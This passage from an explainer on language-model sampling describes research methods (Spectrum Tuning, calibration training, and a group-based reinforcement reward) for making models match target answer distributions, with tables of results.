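Retraining can change both the output matrix and the layers that compute the hidden state. If it succeeds, an ordinary prompt may then be enough to produce the desired distribution. Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning to counter instruction tuning's tendency to weaken the effect of examples in the prompt. They collected more than 90 tasks with varied answers, such as survey responses and random draws. Each training text contains a task description followed by many answers in random order, and only the answers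 count towards the loss. Minimising the log loss on these samples trains the model to match its probabilities to the distribution of answers.

On seven datasets not used in training, the tuned models came closer to the target distributions than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched them in 10 and did worse in one. Their average error, measured by a symmetric variant of KL divergence, was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for instruction-tuned ones. The researchers also counted the distinct valid answers each model gave in 100 attempts at tasks such as generating items of a certain kind.

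| Model | Description only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 |

Three examples in the prompt gave the base models most of the improvement that training did. Spectrum Tuning's main benefit was that it worked without examples. The tuned models performed about as well as base models on general tests, so they lost some of the advantages of instruction tuning. They also often ignored requirements such as "in five words".

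Narrower training can also help. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to draw random numbers from named mathematical distributions. One version of the method calculates the right probabilities for every next token. For example, if the valid answers are 10, 11 and 20, all equally likely, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with probability 2/3. The other version trains on many random draws. Both reduced the error on new families of distributions by a median factor of two to four.

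The training usually beat prompting and adjusting temperature. String Seed of Thought prompts the model to write a random string before choosing. It helped some models but was less reliable than the training and did worse overall. Even when the researchers chose the best temperature for each request after seeing the results, only the smallest untrained model outperformed both of its trained versions.

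Training on numbers also changed how varied the answers were to open-ended requests, such as naming a random city. The share of distinct answers in 100 responses rose from 11% to 49% in Qwen3-14B but fell from 53% to 18% in the smaller Llama model. Arithmetic reasoning generally got worse. Baldelli and colleagues recommend the training mainly for open-ended requests, where an outside random number generator is of little use.

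### Rewarding a group of answers

Reinforcement learning usually scores each response separately, but no single answer to a 70:30 request is right or wrong. If every response in a group gets the same score for how well the group matches the target, methods that subtract the group's average are left with zero. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, solve this by giving each response the reward

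2 × (target probability of its answer − share of that answer among the other responses)

Suppose a model answers A 62 times and B twice when the target is 70% A. Each A gets a reward of 2 × (0.7 − 61/63), or about −0.54, and each B gets 2 × (0.3 − 1/63), or about 0.57, so training makes B more likely. But if all 64 answers are A, they all get the same reward, and subtracting the average reduces every reward to zero, so the model learns nothing. GPT-4o always answered A when asked for this split, so it would be a difficult starting point.

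Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that could usually name the requested distribution but not sample from it. When prompted to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68% before training and 4% after. The next table covers 100 target distributions from five families that were not in the training data. The error is the total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance.

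| Method | Error | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Training with the group reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Training with the group reward worked best, but most of the error remained. Results were much better for opinion surveys and urn draws, which had at most six possible answers. After training on such tasks, the error on new requests was 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.25 at the best of four sampling temperatures.

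These experiments compared training with a few prompting methods on fairly small models. None included a thorough search for the best prompt, so they don't show that training reached a distribution that no prompt could. The mixture of two coins is stronger evidence, because weight tuning reached it and no hard prompt of six flips did. Retraining doesn't produce exact zeros either, because the new weights still feed a softmax. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its theoretical framework, that if training leaves a behaviour with a positive probability, some prompts can make it more likely.
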